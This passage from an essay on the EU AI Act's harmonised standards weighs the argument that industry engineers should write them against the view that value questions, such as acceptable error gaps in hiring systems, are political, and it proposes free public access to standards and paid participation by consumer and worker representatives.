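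Defenders of the system reply that engineers in industry know which tests work, and that few officials could write a good standard on neural networks without them. Companies can comply in another way, and the Commission can refuse to cite a bad text. Sales of the standards also help pay for writing them. Industry does not always write the standards alone. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

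The point about expertise is convincing for technical questions, such as how to synchronise the clocks in a log, but much less so for questions of value. A committee of engineers has no special authority to decide how many more qualified women than men a hiring system may wrongly reject, which is a political decision. A standard is also not entirely voluntary if following it is the only way to avoid an expensive outside assessment.

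Legislators could deal with much of this by setting such limits themselves and leaving the measurement methods to the committees. They could also pay for free public access to all standards with legal effects, and for consumer and worker representatives to help write them. China already publishes its compulsory national standards online for free, so the cost of access is bearable.
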